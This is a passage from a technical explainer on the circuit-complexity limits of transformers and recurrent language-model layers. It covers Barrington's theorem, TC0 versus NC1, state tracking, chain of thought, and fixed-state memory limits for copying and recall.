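The proof is about the unrolled formula, but a real model rounds its state after each token, so its results may differ. Merrill and colleagues have to assume that the difference is negligible. This assumption matters because rounding alone can let a model compute parity.

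### Barrington's commutators

Barrington's theorem converts a Boolean circuit into a list of permutations of five objects. Each item is one permutation if a particular input bit is 0 and another if it is 1. If the circuit outputs 1, the product of the list is a chosen five-cycle, which moves all five objects around a single circle. Otherwise, the product is the identity, which moves nothing.

An input bit needs only one item, the identity for 0 and the five-cycle for 1. Multiplying the last item by the inverse of the five-cycle gives a NOT gate. A product that was the five-cycle becomes the identity, and one that was the identity becomes the inverse five-cycle.

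The AND gate uses a commutator, which applies a permutation $g$ and then another, $h$, before undoing $g$ and then $h$. One list gives $g$ when its input is 1, and another gives $h$ when its own input is 1. The gate joins the first list, the second list, the inverse of the first and the inverse of the second, in that order. If either input is 0, its two lists do nothing and the other two cancel. If both are 1, the product is the commutator of $g$ and $h$.

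For this to work, the commutator must be a five-cycle too. One suitable pair is

$$g:\ 1\to2\to3\to4\to5\to1,\qquad h:\ 1\to3\to5\to4\to2\to1 .$$

An object in position 1 moves to 2 under $g$, back to 1 under $h$, to 5 when $g$ is undone and to 3 when $h$ is undone. Tracing the other positions the same way gives the commutator $1\to3\to2\to5\to4\to1$, which is another five-cycle. Renaming the positions turns any five-cycle into any other without lengthening the list, so the result can serve as an input to the next gate. An OR gate is an AND gate with NOT gates on its inputs and output.

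Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $d$ needs at most $4^d$ permutations. At depth $c\log_2 n$, this bound is $n^{2c}$, which is polynomial in $n$. A machine that can track five objects through any list of permutations can therefore evaluate any logarithmic-depth circuit.

With four objects, the method fails after a few levels. Commutators of permutations of four objects are even permutations, of which there are 12. The commutators of those 12 are four permutations: the identity and the three that swap two separate pairs. These four commute with one another, so their commutators are all the identity, and any further AND gate can produce only the identity. With five objects, commutators of the 60 even permutations generate all 60 again at every level.

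### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

*TC0 wires*, an entry in a tracker of open problems, listed the question of whether TC0 differs from NC1 as open when its maintainer last checked it on 10 August 2026. The entry also describes a proven lower bound that is close, in one respect, to one that would settle the question. In 1997 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a depth-$d$ circuit of threshold gates needs about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to compute parity, with $c\approx2.41$. For a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, this is 2.7 million wires at depth 3 but only 0.2% more than the number of inputs at depth 10. In 2019 Chen and Tell proved that a bound of the same form would separate TC0 from NC1 if it held for an NC1-complete function and for every $c>1$.

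Many proofs that a problem needs large circuits rely on an easily tested property that most functions have and that functions with small circuits lack. Razborov and Rudich called these natural proofs and showed that they can't work against circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, which no fast test can tell apart from random ones. TC0 circuits can compute Naor and Reingold's candidates for such functions. If these candidates are secure, no natural proof can show that a problem is outside TC0.

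The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October 2026, none of which separates TC0 from NC1. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This result shows that the permanent, a polynomial similar to the determinant, has no polynomial-size circuits that only add and multiply. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs end with a diagonalisation argument, which should let them avoid the natural-proofs obstacle.

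But Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), explains that the result doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits and gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Even its Boolean counterpart would be about counting solutions, which is thought to be far harder than anything in NC1. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle the question either, because TC0 and NC1 are both inside P. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

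Another of that month's results looks closer to what Chen and Tell need, but it can't separate TC0 from a larger class. On 24 November OpenAI proved that networks of a certain algebraic kind must grow faster than linearly to test whether all the items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) links this bound to ordinary Boolean circuits. A constant-depth circuit can do the test by comparing every pair of items at once, so the task is in AC0 and therefore in TC0.

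Premise 4 therefore remained a conjecture in early December 2026. Wide belief in it is weaker evidence than it was a year earlier, because that autumn OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many other results had depended on this conjecture about how hard it is to satisfy logical formulas. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

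The argument against transformers depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. Merrill and colleagues include this condition in their main corollary of 2024, but later in the same paper they leave it out when they say that TC0 circuits can't multiply a sequence of general matrices, which also depends on the conjecture. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the argument would fail, but transformers still might not be able to track five objects, because they may be able to compute only part of TC0.

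### Limits that need no conjecture

Some models provably fail at state tracking. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that no fixed-depth transformer with hard attention can compute parity, a simple state-tracking task, at every input length. His proof fixes some input tokens so that nearly every head attends to them. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining tokens, but parity depends on all of them.

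Hao, Angluin and Frank showed in 2022 that transformers are in AC0 if each head attends only to its best-matching position. Finding that position takes only comparisons, with no sum over all positions. Parity is provably outside AC0, so these transformers cannot compute it, and this result does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

A model that can't compute parity can't track five objects either, because any bit string can be turned into a shell game. Each 1 swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2, and each 0 swaps those in positions 3 and 4. The object that started in position 1 ends there exactly when the number of 1s is even.

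| Fixed-depth model | Precision | What it can't do at every length | Depends on TC0 ≠ NC1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hard attention | Any | Parity | No |
| Transformer, softmax attention | Fixed | Parity | No |
| Transformer, softmax attention | Logarithmic | Tracking five objects | Yes |
| Mamba | Fixed number of digits after the point | Parity | No |
| S4 or Mamba | Logarithmic | Tracking five objects | Yes |

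The second row follows from a 2024 proof by Li, Liu and colleagues that fixed-precision transformers are in AC0. The fourth row is Sarrof and colleagues' theorem about non-negative gates.

These limits don't apply to softmax attention with logarithmic precision, which can count by averaging. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 how a softmax transformer can compute parity. One layer averages the bits to find the proportion of 1s, which the transformer uses to identify the position whose number equals the count of 1s. The next layer determines whether that position is odd or even. For an input of length $n$, the signal from a single position shrinks as $1/n$, but normalisation can restore its size.

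Chen, Peng and Wu proved an unconditional limit for multi-layer softmax transformers in 2024. A model with $L$ layers needs vectors whose width grows as a power of $n$ to apply $L$ functions in sequence when the text lists those functions as tables. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier. The tables grow with the text, whereas each swap of five objects is a single token from a fixed alphabet, so the theorem doesn't rule out that some fixed number of layers is enough to track five objects.

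### What a few more layers can do

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), by Liu, Ash and colleagues, proves that a transformer can run any finite automaton on $n$ tokens with a number of layers proportional to $\log n$.

Each layer doubles the stretch of text that each position covers. Before the first layer, each position holds the permutation for its own token. The first layer combines this with the permutation held one token back. The second layer combines the result with the one held two tokens back, which covers the preceding pair, and the third does the same with the one four tokens back. After $L$ layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^L$ tokens, or of the whole text so far if that is shorter.

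For five objects, the MLP in each layer can have just $5^3=125$ hidden units, one for each possible route of an object (its starting position, its position after the first permutation and its position after the second). Twenty layers can then follow the five objects through about a million swaps. If each layer combines four permutations instead of two, it needs three heads and $5^5=3{,}125$ units, and ten layers are enough. These sizes are well within the range of existing language models.

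For any maximum input length, some transformer of fixed size can do the task. The conjecture implies that no fixed depth is enough for every length, but it doesn't determine how quickly depth must grow. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer can recognise any regular language on inputs of length $n$ by repeating the same block of layers a number of times proportional to $\log n$, so the layers don't all need their own weights.

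### Shortcuts at constant depth

Some automata don't need depth that grows with the input. One example is a car on a circular road with three places, where each token is either "drive", which moves the car one place in the direction it faces, or "turn", which reverses its direction. A direct simulation updates the car's place and direction one token at a time. A transformer can take a shortcut with two stages. The first counts the turns before each "drive", modulo 2, to find which way the car was facing. The second adds 1 for each move in the starting direction, subtracts 1 for each move in the opposite direction and takes the remainder modulo 3. For "drive, drive, turn, drive" the sum is $1+1-1=1$, so the car ends one place ahead of its start.

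The order of the tokens matters, since "drive, turn" and "turn, drive" leave the car in different places. But the task breaks down into two counts, and order doesn't matter within each count. The car's six combinations of place and direction behave like the six arrangements of three objects. Tracking the arrangement of four objects breaks down into four counts, one modulo 3 and three modulo 2.

Liu and colleagues prove that the number of layers needed to simulate a solvable automaton, one whose reversible parts break down into counts like these, does not grow with the length of the text. In their general construction, however, the width of the MLP grows in proportion to the length, because the MLP has to take remainders of larger counts.

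The permutations of five objects have no such decomposition. Their commutators never die out, which is also why Barrington's proof works for them.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can also get around the limit by writing down intermediate results before it answers, a method known as chain of thought. For example, it can write out the arrangement of the five objects after each swap. To write the next arrangement, it needs only the latest one and the next swap. The number of layers stays the same, but the model runs through them again for every token it writes, and each run can use the results of the previous ones. The number of dependent steps therefore grows with the length of the text, so the TC0 bound no longer applies.

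How much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how many it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a logarithmic number of steps adds little and leaves transformers within L. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, transformers can recognise every regular language, and with polynomially many they can solve exactly the problems in P. Li and colleagues proved that $T$ written steps allow a fixed-depth transformer to simulate any Boolean circuit with $T$ gates. Blank filler tokens don't have the same effect, because the model can process them all at once. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens is still in TC0.

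Written steps are slow because the model has to produce them one after another, but it can use its layers to reduce their number. With ten layers of doubling, each position holds the combined effect of the last 1,024 swaps, so the model needs to write down an arrangement only once per 1,024 swaps. A million swaps would then take just under a thousand written arrangements instead of a million, plus a few extra layers to find each combined permutation and apply it.

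## How the form of the state update sets what can be tracked

A recurrent layer updates its state once per token, so what a fixed number of layers can track depends on how a single update can change the state. Designers restrict the possible updates because training has to process a whole text in parallel, and richer updates make that take more computation.

### What a product of transitions costs

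Parallel training multiplies neighbouring transition matrices together, and the computation this takes depends on their form. With a state 64 entries wide, as in RWKV-7, multiplying two diagonal matrices takes 64 scalar multiplications and gives another diagonal matrix. Multiplying two dense matrices takes 64³, or 262,144, by the standard method, and each dense matrix has 4,096 numbers to store instead of 64.

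Diagonal matrices need the least computation but are also the least expressive. At logarithmic precision, a fixed number of diagonal layers can compute only functions in TC0, and if the factors are non-negative, the only regular languages the layers can recognise are star-free. Complex factors that depend on the token let the layers recognise regular languages that are not star-free, although the number of layers then depends on the automaton. One complex number is also enough to count modulo $m$, which takes $m$ entries in a one-hot code.

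Each transition matrix in DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can be stored as a few vectors, but their products don't stay that small. A product of $r$ DeltaNet matrices is the identity plus a matrix of rank up to $r$, so after 64 tokens the product of 64-wide transitions can take as much space as a dense matrix. Training software therefore splits the text into chunks, processes all the tokens in a chunk with a few large matrix multiplications, and passes the state on to the next chunk. The work within a chunk grows with the square of the chunk's length, but if that length is fixed, the total work grows only linearly with the length of the text.

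### Several reflections per token

To make $n_h$ reflections per token, *DeltaProduct* computes $n_h$ keys, values and removal strengths from each token and applies the delta rule $n_h$ times. The transition matrix becomes

$$A_t=\prod_{j=1}^{n_h}\big(I-a_{t,j}\,k_{t,j}^{\top}k_{t,j}\big).$$

Each factor corresponds to one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between the value stored under a key and the new value. The keys have to differ because repeated corrections along the same key are equivalent to a single correction. If a token needs fewer corrections, the layer can set the remaining strengths to 0.

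Each key has length 1 and each strength is at most 2, so no factor can make a vector longer, and neither can their product. This keeps the state from growing without limit. Subtracting all the corrections from the identity at once would lose this guarantee, and the resulting matrix would always be symmetric.

Grazzi and colleagues proved that $n-1$ reflections per token are enough to track any sequence of permutations of $n$ objects, but some groups of permutations need fewer. The 24 rotations of a cube permute its four long diagonals in every possible way, and the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron behave like the even permutations of five objects. Any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections, so *DeltaProduct* needs only two reflections per token ($n_h=2$) for both groups, compared with 3 and 4 under the general theorem. The dodecahedron group is nonsolvable, so its word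 problem is NC1-complete, but its rotation matrices contain $\sqrt5$, so rounding errors could build up over a long text.

This saving isn't available for all 120 permutations of five objects. Moving the objects one place around a circle and moving them two places differ only by a renaming of the objects, which is itself one of the permutations to track. If the matrices multiply as the permutations do, the matrices for these two moves must have the same eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues must then include every fifth root of 1 other than 1 itself, of which there are four. A product of $k$ reflections has at most $k$ eigenvalues that differ from 1, so at least four reflections are needed.

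Extra layers can sometimes replace extra reflections. For example, the two-layer DeltaNet construction for regular polygons covers every permutation of three objects, because these are the symmetries of a triangle. The first layer records the parity (odd or even) of the number of rotations so far, and of the number of reflections. The second layer makes one reflection at every token, even if the token stands for a rotation. The parity of the rotations helps choose that reflection, and the parity of the reflections determines how to read the result.

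The trade-off is much less favourable for larger problems. Suppose any of the 120 permutations of five objects can appear as a token. One *DeltaProduct* layer can track them with four reflections per token, which makes its recurrence four times as long. The four-layer RWKV-7 construction makes one correction per token, but its lookup table would need about $6\times10^{21}$ keys, even if it tracked each object separately.

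Merging states is a different problem for *DeltaProduct*, because its transitions can't increase distances. Suppose an automaton can permute three states freely, so that their codes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If another token merges the first two states into the first and leaves the third unchanged, a linear update, with or without an added term, must move the midpoint between the first two corners to the first corner. The midpoint is 0.87 side lengths from the third corner and the first corner is a full side length away, so the update has to increase a distance. Grazzi and colleagues' theorem that products of reflections can recognise every regular language doesn't contradict this, because it uses several layers as well as a large enough $n_h$.

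### Moving entries around

PD-SSM, the model in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, can merge states in one layer. At each token, it multiplies every entry of the state by its own complex number and moves the result to a position that depends on the token. If two entries move to the same position, it adds them. In matrix form, the update multiplies the state by $PD$, where $P$ has a single 1 in each column and $D$ is diagonal.

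A state vector with $N$ entries can track an automaton with $N$ states. A single nonzero entry marks the current state, and each token moves it to the position of the next state. The factors that scale the entries have magnitudes strictly between 0 and 1, so the nonzero entry shrinks at every token, but its position still identifies the state. Merging entries doesn't make the update unstable, because moving and adding entries can't increase the sum of their magnitudes, even when it increases the vector's Euclidean length.

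Two moves in a row amount to a single move, and their factors multiply, so the product of two PD matrices is another PD matrix and takes about $N$ operations to compute. The parallel recurrence therefore takes about as much computation as a diagonal one.

To choose the moves for each token, PD-SSM mixes several stored $N\times N$ matrices and keeps only the position of the largest entry in each column. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) points out that forming all these mixtures at once takes memory proportional to $LN^2$ for a text of $L$ tokens, which is too much when $L$ and $N$ are both at least about a thousand. With $L=N=1{,}000$, the mixtures contain a billion numbers, while the finished moves and factors contain about two million. Picking the largest entry has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so training uses the derivative of a softmax instead.

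A single layer with dense matrices can also run any $N$-state automaton, but the computation needed to combine each pair of matrices grows with $N^3$. Walker and colleagues (2025) try to keep the expressivity of dense matrices with less computation in their structured linear CDEs, for example by using block-diagonal matrices. If a 64-wide state is split into blocks of width 8, multiplying two matrices takes 4,096 multiplications instead of 262,144. Each block can then directly run an automaton with up to eight states, but a larger automaton needs bigger blocks or more layers.

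### The ceiling for linear recurrences

Dense matrices reduce the number of layers and table entries needed, but they don't put linear recurrences in a higher complexity class. Merrill and colleagues proved that every language a fixed-depth linear recurrent network recognises is in PNC1, whatever the form of its transition matrices, even with polynomial precision.

The proof starts from the unrolled recurrence. Constant-depth majority circuits compute each matrix and vector from the layer's input, a tree of arithmetic gates multiplies the matrices, and another tree adds the terms. The circuit stores each fraction as a numerator and a denominator, which adds only a constant number of gates per operation. Finally, the circuit tests whether the output is positive.

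For a stack of layers, the argument needs one more step, because the normalisation and MLP after the first layer work on the digits of its output, whereas an arithmetic circuit produces a value and PNC1 tests only its sign. Merrill and colleagues address this by saying that circuit families are closed under composition, which is clear for Boolean circuits but less clear for PNC1. Their bound on parallel running time doesn't depend on this point, because H. Jung showed in 1985 that Boolean circuits of depth $O(\log n\,\log^* n)$ can evaluate such arithmetic circuits, and chaining a fixed number of these Boolean circuits keeps the depth at the same order.

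$\log^* n$ is the number of times one has to take the logarithm, starting from $n$, before the result is at most 1. For $n$ equal to a million, repeated natural logarithms give 13.8, 2.63 and 0.97, so $\log^* n$ is 3. PNC1 circuits are deeper than NC1 circuits by roughly this factor at practical context lengths.

Diagonal-plus-low-rank models reach the upper bound, since four layers of RWKV-7 or DeltaNet can multiply a stream of 3 × 3 matrices. PD models stay within NC1 at any fixed depth. The difference comes from the number of routes through a matrix product. Each entry in a product of $n$ general 3 × 3 matrices is a sum over $3^{n-1}$ routes, one for each choice of intermediate positions. In a PD product, each starting position has only one route, because each update sends a position to exactly one position. An NC1 circuit can find that route by simulating a finite automaton, and majority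 gates can then multiply the factors along it in constant depth.

PD models can still run any finite automaton, so they can solve NC1-complete problems. But they can't multiply the stream of matrices if NC1 and PNC1 are not equal. This difference between the models appears only if precision grows with the length of the text. The product of a thousand 3 × 3 matrices with entries of $-1$, 0 and 1 can contain numbers of nearly 1,600 bits. At fixed precision, RWKV-7, PD-SSM and dense recurrences can all recognise only regular languages, but they differ in how many layers and how much width they need.

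The upper bound on what these models can compute is slightly lower at logarithmic precision. The output can then take only polynomially many values, so a circuit can test whether it is positive by checking whether it equals any of the positive ones. Merrill and colleagues use this to place these models in a class between NC1 and PNC1.

### What a nonlinear update adds

A nonlinear update can make the next state depend on a test of the current one. Merrill and colleagues show what this adds with a problem called sorted deterministic graph connectivity. The input gives a starting node, a list of edges and a target node. Each node has at most one outgoing edge, the edges are sorted by the node they leave, and no edge leads to a lower-numbered node. The task is to decide whether the path from the starting node reaches the target.

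One pass through the text is enough. The network stores the number of the current node. When it reads an edge from $i$ to $j$, it changes the stored number to $j$ if that number is $i$. Starting from node 1, with the edges 1→3, 2→5, 3→4 and 4→6, the stored number goes 1, 3, 3, 4, 6. Storing it takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits.

The text represents each node as a row of identical symbols, so a fixed alphabet is enough for any number of nodes. To compare its current node with $i$, the network subtracts 1 from the counter holding the current node for each symbol in the row, then checks whether that counter has reached zero. A second counter records the amount subtracted, so the network can restore the old number if the check fails. The update function is a small ReLU network, which can do this check reliably because the counters are whole numbers, so any nonzero counter is at least 1 away from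 zero.

This simple task is L-complete. In an ordinary graph with one outgoing edge per node, an edge may lead back to a lower-numbered node. The reduction therefore makes many copies of the graph and redirects each edge to the next copy. Every path then moves to higher-numbered nodes, and the edges can appear in order.

A linear update can't make this jump directly, because it can depend on $i$ and $j$ but not on whether the state equals $i$. For a fixed number of nodes, a one-hot state and a suitable matrix would solve the problem, but here the number of nodes grows with the text. If some linear recurrence could solve the problem another way, every problem in L would have circuits of depth $O(\log n\,\log^* n)$, whereas the best general bound known is $O(\log^2 n)$.

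With polynomial precision, a nonlinear network can also store a stack of bits in a single number. Two such stacks can represent the tape of a Turing machine, one for each side of the head. In Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 construction, each stack is a base-4 fraction $s$ that uses the digit 1 for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit. To push a bit $b$, the network changes $s$ to $(s+2b+1)/4$. Then $s$ is below 0.5 if the top bit is 0 and at least 0.75 if it is 1, so a ReLU network can tell the two cases apart and undo the push.

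Merrill and colleagues encode the stack in base 2 instead of base 4, which causes an error in the published proof that the base-4 code fixes. In base 2, a 0 on top of a long row of 1s gives a number just below 1, and a 1 on top of a long row of 0s gives a number just above 1. The gap between the two numbers shrinks as the stack grows, so no ReLU network with fixed weights can always distinguish them.

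A Turing machine may need many more steps than its input has symbols, but the network takes only one step per token. The proof therefore pads the end of the input with polynomially many blank tokens. The padded language is still P-complete, and a one-layer nonlinear network can recognise it.

These results also match the upper limits. An ordinary computer can run the network token by token while storing only its current state, which puts the network in L at logarithmic precision and in P at polynomial precision. This extra power makes nonlinear recurrences harder to parallelise. Some of them need circuits with depth of order $\log^2 n$ even at logarithmic precision, unless every problem in L has shallower circuits than anyone has found. At practical context lengths, that is 16 to 20 times the depth a transformer needs.

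### A nonlinear layer with a matrix state

Older nonlinear networks also have a practical weakness, which is the small size of their memory. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, give a nonlinear layer a matrix state like that of a linear one. With one row of the state for each entry of the key, the update is

$$Z_t=\tanh(S_{t-1}W+k_t^{\top}v_t),\qquad S_t=f_tS_{t-1}+(1-f_t)Z_t .$$

The gate $f_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old state remains. It depends on the token, not the state, so the layer can compute all its gates in advance.

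The matrix $W$ is the same for every token, so without the tanh and the gate the recurrence would have a fixed transition and couldn't compute anything outside TC0. With the tanh, it can run any finite automaton. If the gate is close to 0 and the key is $e_1$, the first row $h$ of the state follows $h_t=\tanh(h_{t-1}W+v_t)$, which is an Elman network. Minsky's construction then uses one neuron for each pair of a state and a token. The neuron switches on only if it receives signals from both a suitable old state and the current token, so the nonlinearity makes the transition depend on the token, as a token-dependent matrix does in a linear layer.

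Mishra and colleagues prove that M²RNN can represent everything that nonlinear networks with a vector state can, and they apply this to regular languages. The L- and P-completeness proofs use a ReLU network inside the update and numbers that can grow or need many digits, so they don't automatically carry over to an update with one tanh per token at ordinary precision.

The layer has to process tokens one after another, but it makes up some of the lost time by working on many heads and texts at once. Each step multiplies the state by $W$, and a 64 × 16 state fits the matrix units of a graphics processor at any batch size. Earlier software for vector-valued networks had to pad a batch to 16 texts, so 75% of the multiplication work was wasted when the batch had only four. According to Mishra and colleagues, replacing just one recurrent layer in a mixed attention-and-recurrence model with M²RNN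 keeps training speed within 6% of the original.

Another approach is to guess all the states at once and improve the guesses in rounds of Newton's method, each of which solves a linear recurrence. This requires a matrix of derivatives for every token, and the number of rounds isn't known in advance. One version, ParaRNN, makes those matrices diagonal to save memory, but its neurons then can't affect one another within the recurrence.

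Gated DeltaNet's transition is diagonal plus a rank-one correction, the form that reaches PNC1 in Merrill and colleagues' proof. Mishra and colleagues mistakenly class it as diagonal and therefore no more expressive than transformers. The usual restriction to non-negative eigenvalues does limit Gated DeltaNet, but it restricts the update strengths, not the form of the transition.

### What extra layers can replace

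The effect of depth depends on the kind of update. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026) studies recurrences that use the same transition matrix at every token. Extra layers give these models more memory. A linear network with $L$ layers of $n$ units can return a number it read $p$ tokens ago only if $p\le L(n-1)$. Four layers of five units can therefore reach back 16 tokens with 200 parameters, while a single layer needs 17 units and 323 parameters to do the same.

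Their Theorem 5 states that a single layer whose transition depends on the input can compute a function that no fixed number of fixed-transition layers can, even with nonlinear functions between the layers. A fixed-transition layer only adds up its inputs with fixed weights, so any multiplication of one input by another has to happen between layers. A product over the whole text would then need more and more layers as the text grows.

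But if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, two layers can be enough. A network can multiply any number of positive inputs by taking their logarithms, adding these in a recurrent layer and exponentiating the sum. This is a counterexample to a step in the published proof by Lizaire and colleagues, who argue that if $L$ layers can compute the function, then $L-1$ can too, because the layer below must already contain an earlier value of the product at some position. In the logarithm example, the layer below contains only the separate logarithms, and no single layer of fixed width can compute the product at every length.

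The proof also assumes real-valued inputs and continuous, invertible functions between layers, but the main text extends the conclusion to "arbitrarily complex nonlinearities". That extension fails for text over a finite alphabet if arithmetic is exact, because a fixed-transition layer could store the whole text in the digits of one number and an arbitrary function could compute any answer from it. The conditional TC0 argument assumes limited precision, so for language models it is a better reason to think that fixed transitions can't track five objects at any fixed depth.

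The four-layer automaton proof is consistent with this, because the transitions in its last layer depend on the input and don't commute. That layer performs a multiplication at every token, so the number of multiplications grows with the text while the depth stays at four. The first three layers only choose the matrices, so they couldn't compensate if the last layer's matrices had to be diagonal, because a product of diagonal matrices is always diagonal.

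| State update | What a fixed number of layers can do | Precision | Proved by | Parallel training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transition (S4) | Nothing outside TC0 | Logarithmic | Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal | Cheap |
| Diagonal, non-negative (Mamba) | Among regular languages, exactly the star-free ones | Fixed number of digits after the point | Sarrof and colleagues | Cheap; about $N$ operations per product |
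| Diagonal, complex, token-dependent | All regular languages known to be in TC0 | Finite | Sarrof and colleagues | Cheap; about $N$ operations per product |
| Several reflections (DeltaProduct) | Permutations of $n_h+1$ objects in one layer; all regular languages in several, with large enough $n_h$ | Finite | Grazzi and colleagues | In chunks; recurrence $n_h$ times as long |
| PD-SSM | All regular languages in one layer; nothing outside NC1 | Polynomial for the upper limit | *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*; Merrill and colleagues | About $N$ operations per product, but costly to choose the moves |
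| One correction (RWKV-7, DeltaNet) | All regular languages and a PNC1-complete problem in four layers | Polynomial for the PNC1-complete problem | Peng and colleagues; Merrill and colleagues | In chunks |
| Dense | All regular languages and a PNC1-complete problem in one layer; nothing outside PNC1 | Polynomial for the PNC1 results | Merrill and colleagues | About $N^3$ operations per product |
| Nonlinear, with a ReLU network in the update | An L-complete problem in one layer | Logarithmic | Merrill and colleagues | Token by token, or repeated approximation |
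| Nonlinear, with a ReLU network in the update | A P-complete problem in one layer | Polynomial | Merrill and colleagues | Token by token, or repeated approximation |

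## Recall beyond the window: a fixed state against a growing cache

A suitable update lets a recurrent layer run any finite automaton, but it doesn't increase how much the layer can store. To return a phone number from page 3 of a document, a model must have kept that number and every other number the question could have been about. A transformer's cache still contains page 3, while a recurrent model keeps only what fits in its fixed-size state.

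### Counting what a state can hold

A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values. If two texts lead to the same value, the model responds identically to anything that follows, so it can tell apart at most $2^b$ texts. To repeat any string of $L$ tokens, it has to tell all $|\Sigma|^L$ strings apart, which requires

$$b\ \ge\ L\log_2|\Sigma| .$$

If the strings are random, the model can repeat at most a fraction $2^b/|\Sigma|^L$ of them correctly, so each missing bit halves that maximum. The bound holds for linear and nonlinear updates and for any number of layers, as long as $b$ includes the state bits of every layer.

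The 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 keeps a state of 163,840 numbers in each of its 32 layers, for a total of 5,242,880 numbers, or 10 MiB at 16 bits each. A random token from its vocabulary of 65,536 also takes 16 bits, so this state can hold at most about 5.2 million random tokens. The vectors the model keeps for token shift add about 3% to the state's size.

Ordinary text takes less space because much of it is predictable. Peng and colleagues report that this model compresses recent English Wikipedia articles to 8.47% of their size. That is about 0.7 bits per 8-bit character, so a four-letter word needs about 3 bits. A perfect memory of the same size could therefore hold several times as much prose as random tokens.

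This limit doesn't apply to a bounded window, because a ring buffer for the last 40 tokens takes 640 bits however long the text is. Copying needs a memory that grows with the text, as a transformer's cache does, but the cache is far from compact. An ordinary attention layer of the size used in the Olmo comparison stores 16 KiB (131,072 bits) per token, although fewer than 20 bits would identify the token.

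The counting argument rules out copying at every length only if the number of bits in the state grows more slowly than the text, as it does at fixed and logarithmic precision. With polynomial precision, a single number could store the whole text in its digits. The recurrent models that solve PNC1-complete problems need that much precision, so their state has a fixed number of entries, but the number of bits grows with the text.

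### Copying, lookup and retrieval

Samy Jelassi and colleagues used the counting argument in 2024 to separate transformers from all models with a fixed-size state. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings whose length is exponential in its number of heads. The first layer gives each position the few tokens before it. The second layer produces the next token of the copy by finding where the copy's last few tokens occurred in the original and returning the token that followed them.

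This works as long as no window of that length occurs twice in the original. In a random string of 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, the chance that some four-letter window repeats is about 66%, but for five-letter windows it is about 4%. For a million letters, ten-letter windows are enough. The transformer therefore also uses a short window, but it uses it as a key to search the whole text.

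In index lookup, a simpler task than copying, the model receives a string of $L$ symbols followed by a position and must return the symbol at that position. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer can do this with a size that grows roughly as a power of $\log L$, while a recurrent model needs a state proportional to $L$. The proof for recurrent models treats the state as a message from someone who has read the string to someone who knows the position. The message has to work for every position, so it must contain essentially the whole string.

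If the position comes before the sequence, a recurrent model needs only about $\log_2 L$ bits, because it can count down to the position and keep one symbol. A recurrent model may therefore answer a question about a long document far more easily if the question comes before the document. If the position always lies among the last $m$ symbols, a ring buffer with $m$ slots is enough.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also found a task that favours recurrence. A recurrent model of constant size can check whether brackets match if the nesting depth is bounded, but a one-layer transformer needs a size proportional to the length of the text. Extra layers help transformers with other tasks, such as testing whether two strings are equal. A two-layer transformer can do this with a size logarithmic in the length of the strings, while one-layer transformers and recurrent models need linear size.

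Chain of thought gives a transformer more sequential steps, but it can't restore information that a recurrent model has already lost. Anything the model writes after reading the text depends only on its state at that point, so the written steps add no information about the text. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues used this in 2024 to prove that recurrent models whose memory grows more slowly than the text fail at several in-context retrieval tasks, however many steps they write. The tasks include index lookup and associative recall, where the model must return the value that appeared with a given key. A ring buffer would again be enough for associative recall if the key and its value were always within the last $m$ tokens.

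The same limit prevents these models from deciding whether a list of edges describes a tree, which a transformer can do with chain of thought. Wen and colleagues suggest either letting the model call a tool that searches the original text or adding a single attention layer. With either one and enough written steps, a recurrent model can solve every problem in P.

### Time as well as memory

Attention also takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, because each token's query is compared with every earlier key. Josh Alman and Hantao Yu argued in 2024 that some tasks can't avoid this, such as finding the most similar pair among many documents. Their proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is false because it implies the weaker hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The argument can start instead from the orthogonal-vectors conjecture,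 which says that testing whether any two of $n$ lists of 0s and 1s have no 1 in the same place takes nearly $n^2$ steps. The strong hypothesis implies this conjecture and so can no longer support it, but Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that such consequences can still be true. The conjecture isn't in the list of refuted hypotheses in Williams (2026), *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, and appears to be still open. Alman and Yu's conclusion therefore still holds if the conjecture is true, though there is less reason than before to believe it is. The algorithm behind the refutation has no practical effect on their conclusion, since Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's version is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Fixed-state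 models can't do the document task either, because they would have to remember all the earlier documents to compare them with the last one.

### How many pairs RWKV-7 can recall

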